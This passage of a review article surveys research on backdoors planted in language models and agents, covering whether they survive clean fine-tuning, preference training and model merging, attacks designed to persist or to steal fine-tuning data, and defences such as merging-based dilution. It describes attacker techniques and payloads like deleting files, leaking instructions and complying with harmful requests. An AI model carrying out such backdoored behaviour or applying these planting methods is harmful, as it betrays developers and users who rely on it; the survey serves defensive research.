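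Survival rates depend heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and the developer's data could share some software problems. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was 49% in the smallest agent and 40% in the middle one, compared with 8% and 20% when the researchers kept the problems separate.

Planting the backdoor also made the largest model much worse at coding. It solved 101 of 300 problems on a standard benchmark beforehand and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the two scores would probably not have used the model.

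Zhan and colleagues then tested whether more clean training would remove the backdoor completely. After almost five passes through the 5,000 records, about five more passes lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter agent only from 20% to 17%, and it then levelled off at 16%. When they switched to about 4,900 records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2%. One likely reason is that a model that already fits its training data gets only small gradients from it, so repeating the data does little to the backdoor. However, the new records also showed failed repairs instead of successful ones, and this run lasted longer than the one it was compared with, so either difference could have contributed to the drop.

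### Clean training on an unrelated task

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) examined the opposite case, in which the developer's task is unrelated to the backdoor. It used an unusual trigger, the length of the input rather than its content. Transformers, the models behind almost all current chatbots, track each token's position in the text, so they can learn to behave differently once the text passes a certain length. A long conversation could set off such a backdoor without anyone typing anything suspicious.

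Wen and colleagues planted this trigger while fine-tuning a model on coding tasks. It made the model print the developer's confidential instructions. Before any further training, the model leaked them correctly on every test once the input was a few tokens past the threshold. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, almost the same as a model without the backdoor (91.68%), so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

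The backdoor kept more of its strength than the one in the coding agents, as expected from the gradient argument when the clean data is unrelated. But the two experiments also differed in model, trigger, payload and amount of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Length triggers are particularly vulnerable because clean data often contains long inputs with normal answers, which train directly against the backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding such examples to the poisoned data. Adding 100 reduced the success rate of a backdoor tied to one exact length from about 97% to 78%, while a backdoor triggered by any input above a threshold length still worked 95% of the time. A trigger that covers many inputs seems harder to contradict with a few examples.

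### Preference training and a second dose of poison

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning and then trained the model further with preference training or reinforcement learning. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was an everyday phrase, and the payload was compliance with harmful requests. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals, and poisoning 90 of them (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate of over 90%.

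The next stage used clean data in which people had judged which of two answers was less harmful. Some models were trained on these judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO). Others were trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, using scores from a reward model trained on the same judgements. With both methods, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero at every model size.

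By contrast, clean preference training barely weakened the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining. The payload probably explains much of the difference, because training a model to give harmless answers directly discourages it from complying with harmful requests, but not from producing a terminal command.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor was gone by poisoning the second stage as well, using the same trigger. In the smallest Qwen model, they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs used for DPO. The success rate after DPO was 100%. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it.

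The DPO result alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8% even when the fine-tuning data was clean. Most of the "revived" backdoor could therefore have been a new one. The PPO result is more convincing. Poisoning either the fine-tuning data or 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own. When both were poisoned, the backdoor worked in the larger models, though not in the smallest. The poisoned reward data must have built on something that remained from the poisoned fine-tuning.

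However, the backdoor largely failed to return in the Llama model when the researchers inserted a clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and poisoned PPO. Clean DPO had either removed the backdoor or suppressed it too deeply for this amount of poison to restore it. In another test, the two stages used different triggers, as they would if two attackers had acted independently. The fine-tuning trigger then had only a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after PPO. The danger therefore comes mainly from a single attacker with access to the data for both stages, or from attackers who happen to share a trigger.

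### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

A low attack success rate after fine-tuning can mean that the backdoor is gone, that it is suppressed, or that the test missed it. A small test can easily miss a backdoor that rarely fires. If the payload appears on none of 100 triggered prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles thousands of triggered inputs would misbehave dozens of times.

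The scoring rule can also be too narrow. One backdoor made Llama 2 7B refuse every triggered prompt with a fixed sentence. A researcher re-examined it after an attempt to disable it by switching off parts of the model. The model still refused about 99% of triggered prompts, but it used the exact sentence on only about 65%. Many of the other answers were refusals in slightly different words, such as "we are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Counting only the exact sentence therefore made the attempt look partly successful, although the backdoor had hardly weakened.

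Even a large, well-scored test measures only the model's current behaviour. To find out whether a backdoor is still in the weights, researchers can train the model briefly on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the payload returns. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, using image classifiers in which various cleaning methods had cut the backdoors' success rates to very low levels. The backdoors returned after five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. For two of the best cleaning methods, the average success rate rose again to about 82% and 85%.

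Min and colleagues ran the same test on models that had never had a backdoor, and these did not pick one up. This control matters because a model can learn a new backdoor from very little poison. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant one in GPT-3.5-turbo. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate in models that work with images and text, after two cleaning methods had been applied. Such a quick recovery does not by itself prove that the old backdoor was still there. The paper has stronger evidence from a third cleaning method, after which the backdoor returned much more slowly under the same retraining.

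Some image classifiers did pass the test. When Min and colleagues retrained backdoored models on triggered images with the correct labels, the backdoor stopped working and stayed weak after the new poisoning. To explain the difference, they compared the weights of the cleaned and backdoored models. Retraining with the real trigger had moved the weights far from those of the backdoored model, while ordinary cleaning had left them close enough for a little training to move them back. Developers who download someone else's model don't normally know the trigger, so Min and colleagues also designed a cleaning method that uses a reconstructed one. The backdoor's success rate in models cleaned this way stayed low after the new poisoning in various settings, which suggests that lasting removal is possible without the real trigger.

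A trigger can also survive while its payload changes. Huang and colleagues planted one backdoor in a tool-using agent and then fine-tuned the agent on a mixture of normal examples and examples of a second backdoor. In some cases, the first trigger began to produce the second backdoor's payload instead of its own. A test for the original payload would then give a success rate of zero, although the agent still recognised the original trigger and acted on it. The researchers had made this easier by training the agent to announce each trigger with a set phrase shared by all triggers of the same type.

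### How often does an ordinary backdoor survive?

Huang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a survey, because it covered 115 combinations of backdoors in the same 8-billion-parameter model. The triggers included locations, languages and a formal writing style, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Every backdoor worked almost perfectly at the start. After the second round of fine-tuning, about 56% had stopped working. The others had taken on the new payload, weakened or survived. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors in the agent at once, only about 36% stopped working.

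These results don't measure how often backdoors survive clean fine-tuning, because half of the later training data taught the agent a rival backdoor, which probably disturbs an existing one more than normal examples would. The researchers also counted a backdoor as surviving if its payload appeared on just over 15% of triggered prompts. Still, with the same model and much the same procedure, outcomes ranged from complete loss to complete survival, depending on which two backdoors were involved.

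Survival also varied widely in the other experiments. After clean training, backdoor success rates ranged from almost zero in Sanderson and colleagues' models to at or near 100% in some of the Llama models. The content of the clean data seems to explain a good part of this range. An ordinary backdoor is most likely to be removed when that data covers the same task or rewards the opposite of the payload, and least likely when it mainly repeats what the model already does. How the attacker planted the backdoor also matters. The effects of model size and hidden reasoning varied between experiments, so neither is a good basis for predicting survival.

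Fine-tuning a compromised model on a large amount of fresh, closely related data will probably weaken an ordinary backdoor a great deal, but the developer has no good reason to assume it is gone. When many developers fine-tune the same popular model, the differences in their training may matter more than the average effect, because the same backdoor could disappear from one descendant, keep working in another and lie dormant in a third until further training reactivates it.

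## Backdoors built to outlast fine-tuning, and attempts to remove them

Some attackers who publish a model's weights design the backdoor to survive later fine-tuning. They cannot see the victim's data or settings, so the backdoor's survival depends heavily on how much its design requires them to guess.

### Guessing the victim's task

*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced latent backdoors in image classifiers. People who adapt a published classifier to a new task usually replace its labels, which breaks a backdoor tied to one of the old ones. A latent backdoor instead ties the trigger to a label that the published model does not have yet. The backdoor becomes active when someone trains the model on a task that includes that label, so the attacker has to guess the label in advance. Retraining several layers disrupted the attack but sometimes reduced accuracy.

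In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) designed backdoors in language models to survive fine-tuning. They used BERT, an early Google model that people fine-tuned to classify text. In one test, the victim trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and adding the trigger to any review made the model label it positive. The attacker knew the task but not the victim's learning rate or optimiser. In some tests the attacker also had the victim's exact dataset, while in others they had only a substitute, such as Amazon product reviews.

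Their method applies the gradient argument by penalising the model during poisoning whenever the clean and backdoor gradients oppose each other. They also used rare words as triggers, because fine-tuning hardly changes the embeddings of words that seldom appear in the victim's data.

After the victim's fine-tuning, these backdoors made the model classify at least 99.8% of negative reviews as positive, while accuracy on normal reviews stayed within one percentage point of a clean model's. But an ordinary backdoor also reached 100% in three of the four settings, so the special design mainly protected the attacker against a poor choice of substitute data. The ordinary backdoor failed only when the substitute was film reviews from another website, where its success rate was 14.5% and it cut accuracy on normal reviews by about ten points.

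*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) put the backdoor in a model's first layers, on the theory that fine-tuning mostly overwrites the later ones. The attack also required the victim's data or a substitute.

### P-Trojan

Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan for an attacker who doesn't know how victims will fine-tune the model. The attacker chooses a target task, plants a backdoor in it and publishes the model. Unsuspecting users then fine-tune the model, perhaps several times and on unrelated tasks.

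Before planting a P-Trojan backdoor, the attacker searches for a trigger that makes the gradient for learning the payload similar to the gradient for learning the target task. Clean training on that task should then reinforce the backdoor rather than weaken it. With film reviews as the target task, the search raised the cosine similarity of the two gradients to 0.60, three times that of the ordinary backdoor. P-Trojan still worked on 100% of triggered prompts after the clean training that had weakened the ordinary backdoor.

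The main experiment used three small models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The backdoor's payload was a fixed refusal to answer. The researchers first fine-tuned each backdoored model on clean film reviews, as a user trying to remove the backdoor might. They then trained it on short programming problems and school mathematics. The table gives the attack success rates for the two larger models.

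| Model | Type of backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Rare words as trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Trigger optimised for the payload alone | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen 1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 1B | Rare words as trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
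| Llama 1B | Trigger optimised for the payload alone | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 1B | Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the smallest model, P-Trojan finished with a 99% success rate. Cui and colleagues summarise these results as 99% to 100% persistence, meaning the final success rate divided by the rate at release. The directly edited backdoors persisted about as well in the two larger models, so gradient alignment is not the only way to make a backdoor last. However, these edited backdoors only ever worked on about half of the triggered prompts.

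The best evidence that alignment helps a backdoor survive is the comparison with the trigger optimised for the payload alone. Both triggers came from a search and worked perfectly at release, but only the aligned one survived. They may have differed in initial strength, so alignment may not explain the whole gap. The researchers did not compare P-Trojan with the most similar method, that of Kurita and colleagues.

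### How much P-Trojan depends on later training

P-Trojan's trigger was chosen to benefit from clean training on the target task, which Cui and colleagues describe as the worst case for the attacker. That holds for an ordinary backdoor, but training on programming or mathematics is a harder test for P-Trojan, because nothing in the method aligns the backdoor with that data.

For this harder test on the larger models, the researchers mixed 2,000 clean film reviews into the programming and mathematics training. Developers use this technique, called replay, to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. The researchers also tried leaving the reviews out, and tried freezing part of the model's weights, which is another way to protect against forgetting.

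| Later training of Qwen 1.5B | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Replay of clean reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Part of the weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that methods for preserving an old skill also preserve a backdoor tied to it. This agrees with their theory, which assumes that the model stays at least as good at the target task. However, the evidence comes from one model, and freezing the weights kept that model from learning much programming.

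The attacker therefore benefits if users keep the model good at the target task, but doesn't need to predict the next task. Whether users will maintain the target task is easier to guess than what the next task will be, especially if the target is a skill most users want to keep. P-Trojan also kept a 100% success rate when the target task was school mathematics.

When the researchers reversed the order, the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered prompts after the programming and mathematics training, before any separate training on clean reviews. Without replay, this would be strong evidence that the backdoor can survive unrelated training alone. The paper does not say whether the run included replay, but the model's 90% accuracy on reviews at that point suggests it did.

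The experiments also tested the backdoor less severely than some real fine-tuning would. Each round made three passes over at most 5,000 examples per task, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about 100,000 clean examples to nearly eliminate an ordinary backdoor. The attacker's training set was 40% poisoned, and no model had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

After all the training, the backdoored Qwen 1.5B solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean model, a gap that might alert a user. The two other models showed no such loss. A detector that examines a model's internal activity caught 99% of triggered prompts but also flagged 10% of normal ones, which would be too many for most uses.

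### Harmful behaviour that fine-tuning activates

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave normally until someone fine-tunes them. Fine-tuning acts as the trigger, and afterwards the model misbehaves on ordinary prompts. They also built a version in which fine-tuning activates a backdoor that responds to a keyword.

To prepare such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning on a temporary copy and measures whether the copy misbehaves. They adjust the original to make misbehaviour after fine-tuning more likely, while also training it to behave like a clean model before any fine-tuning. Random changes to the weights during this process help the attack work under different kinds of fine-tuning.

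The researchers tested three behaviours: mentioning a brand in answers, complying with harmful requests and refusing ordinary ones. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Model and behaviour | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
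| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful compliance | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Clean Llama 3.2 3B, harmful compliance | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Phi-2, refusing ordinary requests | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not tested |

The clean Llama model also became less safe after fine-tuning, so the attack accounts for only part of the harmful compliance. Clean models almost never produced the advertising. General instruction data prevented the advertising and the refusals, probably because it teaches the model to give normal answers to the same kinds of question.

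The attack worked better when the attacker simulated fine-tuning on general instructions than on the victim's own dataset. When the victim fine-tuned on medical questions, advertising appeared in 40.1% of the smaller Llama model's answers if the attacker had used general instructions, but in only 2.1% if the attacker had used the same medical dataset. The pattern was the same for programming and mathematics.

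The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's settings, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust. In the smaller Llama model, 43.6% of answers contained the advertising after full fine-tuning on medical questions with the default settings. The rate was 8.8% with LoRA, 0.6% with double the default learning rate and 4.8% with a fifth of the default. They argue that an attacker needs only some of a model's users to activate the behaviour. That is a fair point about a popular model, but a user who departs from the defaults has a good chance of avoiding the behaviour.

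With this attack, safety tests of a published model don't reliably predict how fine-tuned versions of it will behave. The behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing models again after fine-tuning. They also suggest a check that takes less computation: adding noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision to see whether the model starts to misbehave. All their models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, partly because repeated simulation takes a lot of computing power.

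### Stealing the data used for fine-tuning

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that a backdoor in a base model can also reveal the private data others use to fine-tune it. They are a different team from the one that poisoned chatbots during pretraining.

Before releasing a model, the provider trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. A developer then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it to the public. The provider can send the secret instruction to the fine-tuned model without access to its weights, and the model repeats many of the developer's queries. This works because the backdoor connects the instruction to whatever queries the model has learned.

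Private queries can be valuable because someone who has them can often recreate the dataset by getting good answers from another model. In tests on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the provider recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. The figure reached 94.9% for the largest model when the provider knew the first word of every query and how many queries began with each of those words.

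To reach these figures, the provider had to request thousands of outputs, and on average only about 20% to 50% of an output matched the start of a real query. Models without the backdoor also leaked some data. In one comparison, the attack recovered 39.6% of the queries from a backdoored Qwen model and 9.1% from a clean one.

The provider did not have to guess the developer's task, and hardly any of the private queries appeared in the provider's own data. The results reported for mathematics data are identical to those for financial data, which looks like a copying error. But the backdoor also worked in a separate privacy experiment that used mathematics data.

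More fine-tuning made the attack stronger. The average match between outputs and real queries rose from about 10% after one pass through the developer's data to 63% after ten. The gradient argument for fading does not apply in the usual way, because the developer's data supplies the payload instead of competing with it.

The attack relies on developers training a model to predict the queries in their data as well as the answers. Many developers do this, and it is the default in several popular tools. Training only on the answers should remove much of the memorisation that the attack needs.

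Looking for the backdoor is less promising. If the provider uses a meaningless phrase as the secret instruction, asking the model in plain language to reveal its training queries recovers only 6.2% of them, little more than the 4.6% from a clean model. Zhang and colleagues also tried differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example. It reduced the average match from 51% to about 1%, but also reduced mathematics accuracy from 14% to less than 5%.

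### Removal by dilution

*Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, describes a way to defend against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It is meant for a user who has paid an outside company to fine-tune a model and doesn't trust the result, but still has the base model and the clean training data. The user fine-tunes the base model with LoRA on about a tenth of the data, then merges this clean model with the suspect one to dilute the backdoor. The user also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

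The researchers tested the method on eight attacks and five main models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the classification tests, attack success rates started between 57% and 100% and fell to at most 8.9%. The chat backdoor that was hardest to remove responded to harmful scenarios spread over several turns of a conversation. Its success rate fell from 65% to 9.5% in GPT-2 XL, from 38% to 8% in Llama 2 and from 75% to 16% in a DeepSeek model.

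Merging accounted for most of the reduction. In one test on Llama 2, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 12.9%, and the added definitions brought it down to 3.1%. Ordinary accuracy usually fell by less than three points and sometimes improved. A clear exception was a DeepSeek chat model whose score for good answers fell from 93% to 79%, although its backdoor had initially worked only 5% of the time.

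One of the eight attacks was the layerwise attack, which was designed to outlast fine-tuning. Lethe reduced its success rate to 5.3% or less in every test. But ordinary clean fine-tuning also reduced the rate, from 57–81% to 0.3–24%, so the attack was a weak test of Lethe's ability to remove persistent backdoors.

A harder case was a backdoor that activated only when several trigger parts appeared together. Its designers chose this to prevent accidental activation, but the backdoor also proved very persistent. In Llama 2, it still worked every time after clean fine-tuning on either of two tasks, while Lethe reduced its success rate to 3.1% on one and 6.6% on the other. Whether an attacker designed a backdoor to last is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

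Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One trained a clean model and subtracted its changes from the backdoored model to counteract the later merge. This raised the attack's success rate after cleaning from 3.1% to 15.3%, although the paper's text gives 8.6% instead of 15.3%. Another attacker hid the trigger in the definitions and achieved 13.5%. These results are fairly good for the defender, but both tests used the same backdoor, model and dataset.

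The method also depends on a trustworthy base model. A user who downloads a compromised base and has no clean version cannot build the clean model that Lethe needs.

### Removal by adding more backdoors

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, remove an unknown backdoor by planting known ones. The defender first picks two triggers and teaches the suspect model to give the same harmless answer to both. This often makes the attacker's trigger produce that answer too. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to the two known triggers, which usually disables the attacker's trigger too.

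Huang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in tool-using agents, where a second backdoor sometimes took over the first one's trigger. Lin and colleagues found that prompts with different triggers produced similar activity in the model's last layer but different activity in earlier layers. The defender's training makes the last-layer activity more similar.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers disabled individual attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Before the defender's training, one attacker's backdoor depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended on heads in layer 4, as the defender's backdoors did.

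The main tests used a single word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. The payload was an extra word at the start of the answer. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Model | Before | After ordinary clean fine-tuning | After *Backdoor Collapse* method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

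The method also reduced the success rate of backdoors planted through preference data or direct edits of the weights to at most 8.25%. Accuracy on the film reviews used for training barely changed, and the average score on a general knowledge test went from 63.4% to 63.7%. The method was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still worked 23% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested one change in the attacker's tactics, in which the model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. After cleaning, none of 26 triggered prompts succeeded. With so few prompts, the true success rate could still be about 11%, and some simpler methods also reached zero. An attacker who knew the method's main assumption might try to break it by keeping the trigger's internal activity away from that of other triggers, but the paper does not test this.

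### Attacks these methods have not faced

Neither team tested its method on P-Trojan. Lethe's clean model learns the user's task. If the attacker targeted that same task, P-Trojan's alignment could make some of the clean model's weight changes reinforce the backdoor. Merging would still shrink the attacker's weight changes, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do, so the net effect is hard to predict.

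P-Trojan's alignment should offer less protection against *Backdoor Collapse*, whose last step directly opposes the payload by training the model to respond normally to triggered prompts. That step would help the defender only if the P-Trojan trigger had first become linked to the defender's triggers, and an unusual trigger found by search might not behave like those tested.

Cleaning a model with dormant behaviour can activate that behaviour, because cleaning changes the model's weights. *Backdoor Collapse* uses fine-tuning, which is what activates the behaviour, and even random noise can have the same effect. A defender would therefore have to test the model again after cleaning it. With the data-stealing backdoor, the attacker is the base model's provider, so the developer may have no clean base for Lethe to use.

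Neither paper reports training the cleaned models further to see whether their backdoors return, as they did in many of Min and colleagues' image classifiers. The low success rates could therefore mean that the backdoors were suppressed rather than removed, especially after Lethe, since merging leaves part of the attacker's change in the weights.

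## Merging experiments

Lethe weakens a backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one. People who merge models only to combine their skills may get some of the same protection, because merging usually scales down each model's changes to the shared base.

### An ordinary backdoor in a merge of three

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3 8B with LoRA, each on a small classification task. One learned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, another whether a sentence answers a question, and the third whether a tweet contains hate speech. They planted an ordinary backdoor in the sentence-comparison model, which made it print a fixed word instead of an answer. The backdoor worked on every triggered prompt before the merge and on none afterwards.

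The experiments used four merging methods. Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a single factor. Model Breadcrumbs does this too, but first discards the largest and smallest weight changes in each task vector. DARE sets a random selection of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. DELLA also drops changes at random, but is more likely to drop small ones than large ones. The backdoor's success rate was 0% with all four methods in both Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B.

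None of these methods includes a check for backdoors. Their results probably agree because merging three models with equal weights keeps only about a third of the attacker's change. In the earlier invented example, a third was also too little for the payload to outscore the normal answer.

With 500 test prompts per task, a result of zero means the true rate is probably below about 0.6%. Yuan and colleagues did not report training this merged model further, so it is unclear whether the merge removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.

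### Merging as a cure

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) had already proposed merging as a defence against backdoors. They reasoned that the attacker's change becomes a minority once enough other models join the merge. Most of their tests used BERT models that classified text. In the main test, the trigger made a model label positive film reviews as negative. The researchers planted a backdoor with a different kind of trigger in each of five models, then averaged the models' weights.

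| Kind of trigger | Backdoored model alone | Average with one clean model | Average of six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column is needed because a clean model also gets some of these reviews wrong, especially after the attacker has reworded them, and merging cannot be expected to do better than a clean model. The average of six models, five of them with backdoors, came within 11 percentage points of the clean model for every trigger. Each backdoor had a different trigger, so the model carrying any given backdoor made up only a sixth of the merge.

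Averaging with a single clean model removed the backdoor much less reliably, and the result depended heavily on what the clean model had been trained on. The rare-word backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time when the clean model was trained on a different collection of film reviews, and 78.0% of the time when it was trained on Amazon product reviews. For the added-sentence trigger, the rates were 99.4% with the film-review model and 23.9% with the Amazon model. The attacker's share was one half in every case, so the share alone does not determine whether a backdoor survives. Consistent with the theory, the clean model's own changes can also raise or lower the payload's score.

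Training time also affected how well the backdoor survived. One test tried nine combinations of training times. The backdoor's success rate after merging was highest, at 67.3%, when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean model for three. The merging method made little difference. On film reviews, plain averaging and two more elaborate methods gave average success rates between 22.8% and 23.5%.

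Arora and colleagues also merged three backdoored instruction-following models, each with one clean model. One backdoor made its model classify text as positive, and its success rate fell from 92% to 18%, close to the clean model's 15%. Another made its model write a string of the attacker's choosing, and its success rate fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. The third model mentioned a brand in only 3.4% of its answers before the merge, so the fall to 0.2% is weak evidence that merging removed the backdoor. Many of the BERT backdoors survived merges that kept half of the attacker's change, but these three did not.

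### Why the merging weight matters

In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) explained why ordinary backdoors fail when models are merged and designed one that survives. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that people often fine-tune to classify images. They merged one backdoored model with five clean models for other tasks. Four existing attacks had success rates of 89% to 100% before the merge. Afterwards, the highest success rate with any of five merging methods was 28%, and most were below 10%.

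To find out why, the researchers varied the weight of the attacker's task vector from 0 to 1 and tracked how the merged model represented triggered images internally. At a weight of 0, the images were scattered according to what they really showed. As the weight rose, each image moved fairly smoothly towards the region that the model associates with the attacker's label, and at a weight of 1 the images clustered there. Merging methods typically use small weights such as 0.3, at which most of the images were still outside that region.

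An ordinary attack controls how triggered images are classified only at a merging weight of 1, while BadMerging also targets lower weights. It uses a trigger that already tends to mislead the base model, which corresponds to a weight of 0, and trains the backdoor to work at the weights in between. The specially chosen trigger alone gave success rates of at most 52% and the special training alone at most 22%, but together they gave 97% to 100%. The attack works partly because merging does not dilute a weakness in the base model.

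Adding more models to a merge does not necessarily reduce the weight given to the attacker's model. Task arithmetic often gives every model a weight of 0.3 regardless of how many there are, while a plain average of six models gives each about 0.17. Under task arithmetic, BadMerging's success rate fell only from 100% in a merge of two models to 92.5% in a merge of eight. The attacker's weight was the same in both, so the drop probably came from interference by the other models.

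The attack could also affect tasks that the merged model had learned from other people's models. For example, a backdoored model for recognising everyday objects made the merged model misclassify traffic signs containing the trigger as stop signs 93% to 99% of the time. Testing the attacker's model only on its advertised task would not reveal this.

### Surviving a merge of language models

BadMerging relies on features of image models. When Yuan and colleagues adapted it to Llama, the attack never worked, even before the merge, so its 0% success rate afterwards can't show whether merging dilutes a backdoor. They also left out part of the original method.

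In the Merge Hijacking attack, the attacker looks for a weight change that produces the payload on several kinds of tasks, because a change tied to one task might not work on prompts meant for the other merged models. The change must also be strong enough to produce the payload after merging dilutes it. The attacker doesn't need to know which models or merging method the victim will use.

In the merge of three Llama models, the attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the merging method and the task. In Qwen and Mistral, the lowest rate was 89%.

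Making a backdoor stronger is easy if the attacker accepts damage to the model. *LoBAM* (2024) found that earlier merging attacks become ineffective when the attacker fine-tunes with LoRA, and restored their effectiveness by amplifying the difference between a malicious model and a benign one. Yuan and colleagues tested this approach at two strengths. The table gives their results for Llama with task arithmetic.

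| Model in the merge | Attack success | Accuracy on sentence comparison | Accuracy on question answering | Accuracy on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | none | 77.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 0% | 68.2% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| LoBAM, weaker | 0.4% | 54.6% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| LoBAM, stronger | 100% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 74.4% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

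The stronger version of LoBAM survived the merge completely, but the merged model was no better than chance at comparing sentences. Before the merge, the attacker's model got none of these questions right with the stronger version and only 6% right with the weaker one. Anyone who tried either model on its advertised task would have rejected it. Merge Hijacking did far less damage because the change it amplifies includes less that is unrelated to the backdoor.

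The weaker version of LoBAM succeeded on 72% to 76% of triggered prompts in Qwen and 79% to 88% in Mistral, but it almost never worked in Llama. The strength a backdoor needs to survive merging therefore differs between models, and an attacker who knows the base model can test in advance how strong the backdoor must be.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the attacker's share of the merged model and the number of models merged. Merge Hijacking still worked well at a share of 0.2, but much less often at lower shares. Its success rate stayed at 100% as the number of models rose from two to six. A plain average of six models would reduce the attacker's share to 0.17, so either the attack still works at that share or the attacker's model had a higher share in this test.

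For most of these tests, the researchers trained their own models on a few hundred examples. In a more realistic test, they merged a backdoored model with two public mathematics models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoor worked on 81% of sentence-comparison prompts and 77% of mathematics problems. In another, they planted the backdoor in a mathematics model and merged that model with a public programming model. The backdoor then worked on 97% of mathematics problems and 93% of programming problems.

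Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples left the attack's success rate at 100%, and removing a fifth of the weights afterwards did not lower it. But 300 examples is very few, and in earlier experiments clean fine-tuning often needed far more to weaken ordinary backdoors. The paper also reports a merge with two malicious models, but the success rates are identical to accuracy figures given elsewhere, which suggests a copying error.

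### When backdoors add up or cancel

Pawlak and colleagues compare the backdoor vectors of different attacks to study how a backdoor will interact with the other models in a merge, which its success rate does not measure. They measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They also add one vector to a model that contains the other and check whether the original attack becomes stronger.

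In experiments merging image models, two backdoors reinforced each other strongly when they differed only in the random seed or in where the trigger appeared in the image. The effect was weaker when the backdoors had different target labels or came from different datasets. If an attacker publishes several models with similar backdoors, merging them may therefore preserve much more of the attack than any one model's share of the merge would suggest.

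The effect sometimes worked in only one direction. For instance, a small amount of an ordinary backdoor vector strengthened BadMerging, but BadMerging's vector did not strengthen the ordinary backdoor.

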